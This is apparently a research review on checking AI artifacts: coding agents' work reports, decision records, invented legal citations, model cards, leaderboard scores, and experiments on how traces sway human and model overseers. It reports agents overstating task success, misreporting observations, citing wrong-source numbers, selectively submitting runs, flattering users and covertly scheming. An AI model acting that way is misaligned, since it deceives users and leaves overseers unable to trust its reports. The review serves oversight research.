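The rates can't be assumed to hold for agents in general, because the researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus and made them large because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. The classification of reports also depends on one model's judgement. The model gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of reports, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Counting opened files doesn't require this judgement, and neither would counting the plainest false claims, such as an agent saying it had read 240 proofs when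 it had opened one.

False reports also appear in other kinds of task. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents that build or modify other agents. In one part, it compared the modified agents' claims about their own work with logs of what they had changed, and found a contradiction in 13 of 33 runs. Some coding agents also reported that their code worked although its final version had never run. (*Hearsay* and these two benchmarks use controlled tasks, while *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false reports from everyday use.)

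### What was done, and why

Even a complete and accurate log of a bank's lending agent might show only that the model received an application and refused it, not that it did so because of the applicant's postcode. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes two cases for a proposed standard format for decision records. A record of the inputs and rules is enough to reconstruct a decision made by written rules, but when a machine-learning model makes the decision, the record covers the authorization around the model's output and not the reasoning inside the model.

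In Arslan's example, a customer asks to borrow 40,000, but the model misreads the request and enters 4,000. Janus checks the smaller amount against the lending limit, approves it and logs every step correctly. The log shows that the model entered 4,000 but omits what matters here, the reason it did so.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning traces out of their recorder because traces differ between models, raise privacy concerns, and may be something providers forbid customers to log. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to include them. A ledger outside the harness could confirm that the model wrote a particular trace just before it refused the loan. If the trace gives the applicant's debts as the reason, though, the ledger can't show whether the debts affected the decision. To find that out, someone would have to change the debts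 or the postcode and run the model again.

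## Observed failures in deployed systems

Few people outside a laboratory can rerun a loan application with a different postcode. They usually discover a failed artifact when it conflicts with something they can see, such as a bank statement or a program that crashes. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their debts are too high. There are three possibilities:

| The stated reason | What happened | What the applicant's bank statements show |
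|---|---|---|
| False | The debts are low | The reason is wrong |
| True, but uncoupled from the decision | The debts are high, but the model refused because of the postcode | The reason is right |
| True, and it drove the decision | The debts are high, and the model refused because of them | The reason is right |

In the last case, the refusal may still be unfair, but the applicant knows what to dispute. Field studies mostly detect false reasons, because outside observers can't tell the other two cases apart.

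### Objections from developers

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, using logs that developers had chosen to publish from 1,639 code repositories. A language model identified episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass discarded almost half for lack of evidence. In 22.58% of the remaining 16,118 episodes, the agent misreported its own work. In one, a developer asked for an item-by-item check of a task, and the agent reported that all ten items were complete. The developer's next message contained a database error from the feature in question.

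The 22.58% is a share of objections, not of sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so fewer than 18% of sessions would contain such an episode even if each came from a different session. The real share of sessions with a false report could be higher, because the search could not find false reports that developers silently worked around or never noticed.

Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes fell, so misreporting did not necessarily become more common. Part of the growth in its share may come from a change in the tools people used. Misreporting made up 26.7% of episodes with agents run from a command line and 20.4% of those with agents inside a code editor, and the command-line sessions were concentrated late in the period. Within each group, the upward trend was not statistically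 significant.

### Claims that agents took back

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' misreporting episodes. It kept the 297 cases in which the agent, once challenged, admitted that its claim was wrong or unsupported, and for which the original records were available. The records were good enough to classify what had gone wrong in 258 of these cases, for a total of 339 claims.

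| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent changed one form and reported that all changes were in place, but the page's other controls still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without testing it separately |
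| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new fix was running and healthy, based on a check of the previous version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. The paper calls all these claims unfaithful, meaning that they were false or that the agent's records did not support them. This is closer to correctness than to causal coupling, but an unsupported claim can also be uncoupled. In one case, an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and kept only the output line showing that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied. The agent then reported "All clean". The tool can print that line whether or not it finds errors, so the agent had no basis for its report, and a later check did find an error. If the code had been clean, the same report would have been true, and probably nobody would have questioned it.

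The same paper also measured how common such claims are, whether or not anyone had objected to them. The researchers took a random sample of sessions, chose one report from each where they could, and compared 435 reports with the records of the work. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, a much higher share of reports (80.4%) was misleading, but that figure covers only reviews the agent had left incomplete. The 37.24% figure describes developers who publish their logs, and the researchers may have missed some unfaithful claims.

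A detector built on GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the unfaithful claims in these reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given just a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. Because the detector reads the agent's own records, it can't correct for anything missing from them.

### An upload to the wrong place

In one of the admitted cases, a user wanted a coding agent to resolve conflicts between a software project's existing code and a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into the project. A contributor had made the changes in a fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent merged the two sets of changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done."

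The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent checked which branch (a named line of changes) the pull request followed and tried uploading to a branch with that name, but the pull request did not change. The agent eventually found that it had uploaded its work to the main project, while the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's fork. It connected to the fork, uploaded the merged changes there, and confirmed that the pull request now contained them and had no conflicts.

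The merge, the tests and the first upload had all happened, so a reviewer looking for evidence of work would have found plenty. The pull request exposed the error because it was an independent record of whether the changes had arrived. If the user had accepted "Done" and moved on, the study would not have included the case. Across the included cases, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes).

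### Complaints on Reddit

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, most of them focused on coding or running models. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which a user described an agent handling a task unexpectedly. These posts contained 6,623 separate failures, of which 679 (10.3%) were false accounts of what the agent had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. Misrepresented references made up only 0.8%.

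These percentages don't measure how often agents fail, as Mittal and colleagues showed by surveying 73 experienced users. Each participant read descriptions of five of the 23 types of failure and said whether they had experienced them. How often Reddit users complained about a type of failure was almost unrelated to how many survey participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). For example, 15 of the 17 people asked had seen an agent defer to them despite opposing evidence, but this accounted for 1.4% of the failures reported on Reddit. The failures participants recalled without prompting were also a poor guide to what they had experienced. Of 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody in the survey mentioned it before reading the description.

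Participants also expected the most serious failures, including false accounts of an agent's actions, to be the hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and some were guessing about failures they had never experienced. But if the participants are right, complaints underrepresent the failures that overseers most need to know about.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings are unusual because the opposing side has a reason to look up every case a filing cites. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced invented citations or other false material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and coverage is best for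 the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most cases involve people representing themselves.

The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert gives these figures for 2026:

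| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, but part of it may be due to a delay in finding cases. If the table goes by the date of each decision, about 940 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. The counts for recent quarters may therefore rise as well.

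These counts can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated citations that are correct, or false ones that no one checked. A case is also counted only if a judge writes about the problem. An analysis at Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, covered the American lawyers in the database. It left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about invented citations at a hearing, because no written opinion had followed. Invented references in official reports and scientific papers are probably less likely to come to light, because no opposing lawyer checks them.

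Even when a court finds an invented citation, its origin may remain unknown. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two nonexistent cases in an appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them but denied that generative AI had written that section, and the court did not determine where they came from. A commercial tracker still listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is more explicit about this uncertainty, describing its 100 British cases as "suspected and confirmed".

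A citation to a real case can also misstate what the case says. Charlotin's entry for one British case lists one fabricated precedent and four misrepresented ones. Looking up a citation reveals that a case doesn't exist, but finding a misrepresentation requires reading the case. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

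### Audits of search and research tools

Auditors can avoid depending on complaints by choosing the questions themselves and checking every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools with retrieval gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. In an earlier audit of commercial AI search engines, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. Both audits predate the current models, so the rates may have changed.

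These audits measure whether citations support the answers, so they can't detect post-rationalization. A search engine could write every answer from memory, add supporting citations afterward, and still get a perfect score.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

AI agents can now run experiments and write complete research papers about them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that agents wrote for a benchmark rather than in everyday use. The benchmark's released files include everything the agents produced, so individual numbers can be traced. Nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems, and only 21 of the 135 resulting papers passed the benchmark's integrity check.

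People reading about such results tend to assume that the agents invented their data. To find out, the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. After they set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 211 reported results remained. Of these, 158 matched the right result in the agent's files. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and only six did not appear as results at all. After adjusting for how they had chosen the numbers, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values from the wrong source. (The 53 unsupported numbers out of 211 don't give an error rate, because the sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace.)

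One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that score belonged to the baseline the method was supposed to beat. Another reported a figure of 1.57 for the extra operations a quantum circuit needed, but the only matching record was a line showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Simply searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor check, since it accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. To rule out coincidences, it tests whether slightly different numbers would match just as well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable. But most of the numbers it could not certify were traceable too, so failure to certify a number is not evidence that the number is wrong.

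### What complaints and confessions do to the rates

Suppose that 1,000 work reports contain 300 false claims that a task is complete and 100 wrong explanations of what caused a bug. Users notice half of the false completion claims, because the program doesn't work, but only a tenth of the wrong explanations. When they object, the agent admits the error 80% of the time. (These figures are fictional.)

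```
                          actual    noticed    admitted
False completion claims     300        150         120
Wrong explanations          100         10           8
```

A study of only the admitted errors would find 128 of the 400 errors and put the share of false completion claims at 94%, when the real share is 75%. The 69.3% figure for overstated success among the admitted claims may be too high for the same reason. If a new version of the agent admitted only 40% of the errors that users raised, the number of cases would halve even though its reports were no more accurate.

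An admission can also be wrong. It is a self-explanation that the model writes after a user objects, and agents often defer to users even when the evidence contradicts them. The study of admitted claims therefore checked each claim against the records, and left 56 unclassified because the records were inconclusive.

Public reports are also a selective record of failures. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on X for evidence of AI systems covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of their users or developers. They found 698 incidents in 183,420 transcripts. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold in about six months, while posts discussing the subject rose 1.7-fold. Because the transcripts came from a keyword search of what people had chosen to post, neither the share nor the increase can be generalized to all conversations with AI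 systems.

### Why true but uncoupled reasons rarely come to light

If a bank tells an applicant they were refused because of high debts, and their debts really are high, they have nothing to report to a database or complain about online, even though the bank's model might have refused them because of their postcode. Asking the model may not help either, since models can misdescribe their own methods, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it added numbers. Similarly, some of the 273 sampled work reports in which researchers identified no unfaithful claim could have been true only by luck.

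Such failures are usually detectable only when someone can compare several decisions or see what the artifact left out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. The results were real, but they were partly due to luck. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed selection that went beyond what the task's rules allowed. They could do this because they had the agents' full transcripts, including the runs left out of the final report.

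## Audits of model cards

Readers of a model card usually see only the results the developer chose to publish. Most audits of model cards check the text against a list of what a card should contain. These audits can find missing information, but even a complete card may describe tests that were not run on the model people use or did not inform the decision to release it.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each trained model. Their main concern was that a good average can hide poor results for some people. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which the judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But its secretaries were white women and its Black factory workers were men. Mitchell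 and colleagues therefore asked for test results for separate groups and for combinations of groups, along with the model's version, intended uses and test data.

Cards have grown a lot since then. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 recent cards from nine developers, gives the length of the GPT-6 Astra card as 28,000 words. But for a card of any length to be evidence of why a developer released a model, three things have to be true:

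| What has to be true | How it can fail even if every number is accurate |
|---|---|
| The card describes the model that the developer tested | The card for a modified model repeats the original model's scores |
| Users get the model that the developer tested | The developer tests one version and releases another |
| The results influenced the decision to release | The developer would have released the model whatever the results |

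The original template has a field for the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, which helps identify the model the card describes. None of its nine sections covers why the developer released the model.

### Surveys of what cards contain

The largest survey, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MetaGAI* that the survey found sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

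*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compiles 43 ethical requirements for documentation, mainly from published guidelines, and compares ten model cards with them. All ten cards discussed the quality of the data, training or results, and six assessed risks. None explained how the developer would keep checking the model's accuracy. Earlier studies had praised five of the ten cards, so ordinary cards may well do worse.

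In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found cards for 498 and safety-specific content for 376 (75.2%).

Their analysis relied on searching for safety-related words, which can't distinguish a warning from a test. For example, 256 models had documentation containing words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, but their developers didn't necessarily test for them. Outsiders can't rerun tests that a card doesn't describe, and Chae and colleagues report that safety sections often contain general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone tested it or what went wrong.

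The amount of such wording was almost unrelated to a model's downloads. *What's documented in AI?* had found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads, but the two results are compatible. Nearly all of the 500 models had a card, so Chae and colleagues were comparing how much the cards contained, not whether they existed.

Cards for modified models often reuse content from the original model's card, according to *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026). Any reused test scores describe the original model. Readers may not notice, since few trace a model's ancestry very far. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software with them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users looked beyond a model's immediate parent. The response rate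 was low, at about 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited users.

### Two audits that disagree about xAI

Two audits from December 2025 reached opposite conclusions about the developer xAI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and xAI tied for the lowest score with 14 points. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models and put xAI among the best developers, at about 80%.

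The audits measured different things. Of the index's 100 indicators, 34 cover what went into a model, such as its training data and computing power, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their score to safety evaluations and critical risks. The index also assessed Grok 3, while their review of leading models' documentation covered the later Grok 4.1. They produced their scores by using three language models to classify whether material from a web search covered each topic in detail, briefly or not at all. Neither audit checked whether companies' disclosures were true.

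The average score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive, because Wan and colleagues had changed many of the indicators and added new companies. Six of the 13 companies did not submit a report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. One of them, Mistral, had taken part in 2024 and lost 37 points. Meta lost 29 points even though it submitted a report. Companies did withdraw some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

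No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory of the answers.

Mamirov and colleagues also write that developers rarely update their documentation when they change a model, though they did not measure this. All 13 companies in the index published a change log, but a developer can log a change without repeating the tests in the card. Checking the claim would require comparing the dates of model updates with the dates of card revisions and new tests.

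### Cards written by language models

Because writing documentation takes time, researchers have built systems that do it automatically. Toma and colleagues developed MCGenie, which uses a language model to write a card from a model's files and any associated paper. They tested it on 48 popular models that already had long cards. The generated cards had an average similarity of 0.9 to the existing ones, where 1 means almost identical in meaning.

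In some of the most similar sections, both cards had little or nothing to report, so a generated card can score well by omitting the same information as the existing one. Results for combinations of groups, which were central to the original proposal, were missing from 44 of the 48 existing cards and 41 of the generated ones.

Toma and colleagues also had language models check each section against the files that the generated card cited. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. One error concerned Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. The card accurately repeated the paper's figure of 80 frequency channels in the model's input, but that version of the model uses 128, according to its configuration file.

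Nobody ran the models as part of this check, so a generated card that repeats the 90% accuracy reported in a developer's paper would pass even if the released model achieved only 80%.

MCGenie's cards also included a reason for the choice of test data in 27 cases, compared with 19 for the existing cards. Some of the extra reasons may come from the papers. But the checks also found guesses at missing details in MCGenie's cards, and a guessed reason would be a post-rationalization of someone else's choice.

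*MetaGAI* compares generated cards with reference cards that were also written by language models. For each of 2,541 entries, the models wrote the reference card from a paper, its code repository and its Hugging Face page. The systems under test then wrote a card from the paper alone. One score, completeness, is the share of the reference card's filled-in fields that the new card also fills in, regardless of content. Other language models rate the quality of the content separately.

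Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct performed best on model cards, filling in 79% of the fields and scoring 4.55 out of 5 for quality. However, Zhang and colleagues had used the same model to select the evidence for the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage because it would tend to pick out the same information again. They recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check.

A generated card can still depend on the developer's tests if it is based on files that record their results. An auditor could check whether the card depends on the files by changing a score in them, generating the card again, and seeing whether the changed score appears. Checking whether the files match the model would require rerunning the test.

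### The Llama 4 Maverick score

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In its announcement, Meta reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" that differed from the downloadable one. LMArena is a public leaderboard on which people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one.

After users raised questions, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version to appeal to human voters. LMArena also changed its policies and added the public version to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

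heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of its entry. But the label did not tell readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the two versions' replies. The leaderboard version wrote longer replies, used more bold and italic text, sounded more enthusiastic and complimented users on their questions more often. The two versions barely differed in refusals or harmful information, although this may be because few of the prompts gave either version a reason to refuse. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons that people had voted on. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the same long, heavily formatted replies in these comparisons,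 often with emoji.

The score was real, and Meta had attributed it to an experimental version. An audit that checked only whether the announcement reported a test result would have given Meta credit. People discovered the problem because they could download the public model and compare it with the leaderboard entry. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the models, advises readers of any leaderboard to check that the tested system is the one the developer released.

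*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) suggests that some of LMArena's wider problems developed gradually, through design choices and concessions to certain large providers.

### Checking which model users get

For a model that anyone can download, the simplest check is a fingerprint of its parameter file, computed with a hash function like those used to protect logs. If the developer puts the fingerprint of the tested file in the card, anyone can compare it with that of the file they downloaded. A version name is much weaker evidence, because a developer can change a model and keep the name. A matching fingerprint shows that the two files are the same, but not that the scores are right. To check the scores, someone has to rerun the tests with the original prompts, settings and scoring rules. Wan and colleagues found that companies often published too little detail for this.

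Most people use the leading commercial models through an online service and never receive the file. If the model's parameters are public, an auditor can run a copy and compare its answers with the service's. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the auditor has to compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose the auditor asks the same yes-or-no question 100 times in each place. The copy answers "yes" 70 times, and the service 50 times. (These figures are fictional.)

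```
difference                                    =  0.70 − 0.50                    =  0.20
standard error if the models are identical    =  √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈  0.07
difference ÷ standard error                                                     ≈  2.9
```

Identical models would produce a gap this large only about 0.4% of the time. But if the auditor tries 100 questions, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will show such a gap. The auditor therefore has to correct for the number of questions or combine them into a single test.

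A real difference can also have several causes. The service may use other parameters, add hidden instructions to each prompt, or save money by storing the parameters at lower precision (quantization). Some of these changes may be harmless, but the scores in the card still came from a different system. A service could also hide a difference by recognizing the auditor's questions and sending them to the tested model. The regulatory audits discussed earlier have the same weakness. If the parameters are secret, an outside auditor has no copy to compare and can only check whether the service's answers change over time.

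Hardware attestation could help auditors check model cards when a model's parameters are secret. Some processors can sign a statement identifying the software they have loaded. For a model card, the statement would need to include the fingerprint of the parameters, the test program and the resulting score. If the machines that serve users signed statements with the same fingerprint, an auditor could confirm, without seeing the parameters, that users were getting the tested model. The auditor would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer and inspect the test program.

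Attestation wouldn't reveal tests that the developer left out. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and tests each version on its own set of 400 questions. The best of the ten will score about 83% on average, by luck alone. The developer could publish an authentic statement for that score and release the version that achieved it. To prevent this, the developer would have to register every test in advance with someone outside the company.

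### Whether the results influenced the release

To find out whether the tests influenced the release, an auditor would need to know what the developer would have done if the results had been worse.

A threshold that the developer set before seeing the results is useful evidence. In a fictional example, a company commits in January not to release a model that completes more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. Its new model completes 24% in May, and in June the company publishes a card that gives the limit as 30%. The card accurately reports both the score and the current limit, and the model appears to pass. Only a dated copy of the January commitment, held by someone else, would show that the company moved the limit after seeing the result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* includes an indicator for whether companies disclose their risk thresholds, but disclosure doesn't show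 when a company set its threshold or whether it would have followed it.

A model card's publication date is weak evidence of whether the tests it reports informed the decision to release the model. A company may finish its tests before the release and publish the card a month later, or it may publish the card on release day after managers had already committed to that date. When a card is late, an auditor needs to know when the company ran the tests and who saw the results before the release. People who use the model before the card appears also have to decide whether to trust the model without it.

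A developer that has never cancelled a release may still take its tests seriously. If a model fails, the developer can add safeguards and test it again until it passes. The results then influence what the developer releases, even though every published card shows a pass. Wan and colleagues note that several companies have described something similar, saying they needed safeguards to bring biological risks down to an acceptable level before release. An auditor could check these self-reported accounts against dated records of the failed test, the changes that followed and the repeat test, and ask whether anyone had the authority to stop the release if the model failed again.

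## Experiments on the people and models that read the artifacts

Most people who receive an explanation or a model card just read it and then accept or reject the decision. Researchers have tested the effect of reading alone by giving people and models artifacts that contain no information about how a decision was made.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Psychologists call an explanation placebic if it looks like a reason but adds no information. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested such explanations on 189 people who were learning at what age Americans should start claiming their state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases, saw the best age for each, and then took a test of ten more. A third also got useful explanations, such as that a person with a long life ahead should claim later because the monthly payments will be larger. Another third got placebic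 ones, such as that claiming at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. The rest got none.

The average test error was 2.52 years with useful explanations, 2.87 with none and 3.05 with placebic (empty) ones. Only the difference between the useful and placebic groups was statistically significant. Yet these two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations, so nobody could have identified the placebic explanations from a satisfaction survey. However, people given placebic explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people given none.

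Shymanski and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues, in which placebic explanations were as effective as real ones at raising trust in a system that recommended healthy choices.

### Citations chosen at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations with each answer. The citations were either web pages found by searching for the finished answer or, for other participants, pages from other people's questions. Neither kind could have influenced the answer, so even the relevant citations didn't show how the chatbot had produced it.

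Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, trust was 0.39 points higher with relevant citations and about 0.13 points higher with random ones. The difference for random citations could easily be due to chance, although the abstract reports that citations increased trust even when they were random.

Participants could move the mouse over a citation to see its web address, which the study counts as checking even if they didn't open the page. They checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). They gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, perhaps because doubtful readers check more often. When they had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than other participants trusted answers without citations, but they didn't trust the chatbot's next answers any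 less.

A much larger experiment, Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), found a small but reliable effect. It showed 4,927 Americans AI-written answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between valid links and broken or invented ones. Only Ding and colleagues found that bad citations earned less trust than good ones, perhaps because the address of a random page often shows that it is irrelevant, while an invented link may look relevant.

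References also made people click more and spend longer on the results. Highlighting the passages the model was more or less certain about lowered trust by 0.157 points, a larger change than references caused.

### Explanations that improve judgement

More trust is a problem only when the answer is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) therefore measured separately how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves. The problems came from a hard engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

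| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the table, traces made people accept 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. People with traces judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, the same as people with two-sided arguments, compared with 53.8% for people given nothing. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them and that only the two-sided arguments help. Each figure in the table is based on about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points, such as the drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided arguments, could be chance.

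Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided arguments, at 83%, compared with 56.5% for the traces. Yet the arguments had the least basis for describing that process, because a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them after DeepSeek-R1 had answered. Similarly, a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite, found that people who saw one explanation at a time trusted unfaithful ones as much as genuine ones.

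Other experiments also found benefits. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about assessing trust. A model's explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. These averages don't show how the volunteers did when the model was wrong.

The layout of a trace may matter too. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to find planted errors in traces presented in six formats. In the most popular format, which set out a plan and then carried it out, people located 57.1% of the errors, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step traces. They also reported errors in 19.2% of the sound plan-based traces and 7.7% of the sound step-by-step ones, but each person judged each format only once, so this second gap amounts to about three answers.

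### Traces that only assert checking

Companies increasingly have one model review another's work, and the reviewer often sees an account of how the work was done. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an account makes the reviewer gullible.

In one of the 19 tasks, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville, with good food, good service and low prices. The overseer sees four restaurants, seven excerpts from real customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The recommendation is either the right restaurant or one that fails exactly one of the user's requirements, in this case price. In one of the excerpts, a customer complains about an $80 meal.

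The recommendation came with no trace or with one of three increasingly elaborate ones. The shortest listed four steps. A longer one listed each requirement and marked it as met. The most elaborate also included a statement that the requirement the wrong restaurant fails had been double-checked. The researchers produced all three from templates, so nobody had done the checking. In half the trials, each review had a label naming the restaurant it described. Five models judged every version three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgements.

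An overseer can reject more work because it has become better at spotting errors or because it has become more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study tasks such as watching a radar screen, separates the two:

```
sensitivity  =  z(share of flawed work rejected) − z(share of sound work rejected)
criterion    =  −½ × [ z(share of flawed work rejected) + z(share of sound work rejected) ]
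```

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A more negative criterion means a greater readiness to reject. In a fictional example, two overseers have the same sensitivity but different criteria:

| | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
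| Overseer A | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Overseer B | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 | 74% |

B distinguishes good work from bad as well as A does, but its accuracy is lower because its threshold for approval is higher.

The traces in the experiment had this second kind of effect. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors whatever the trace claimed, and in 98% of these cases they named the requirement that the restaurant failed. But three of the five models rejected a much larger share of correct recommendations as the traces became more elaborate. The table gives these shares.

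| Overseer | Unlabelled reviews, no trace | Unlabelled reviews, most elaborate trace | Labelled reviews, no trace | Labelled reviews, most elaborate trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

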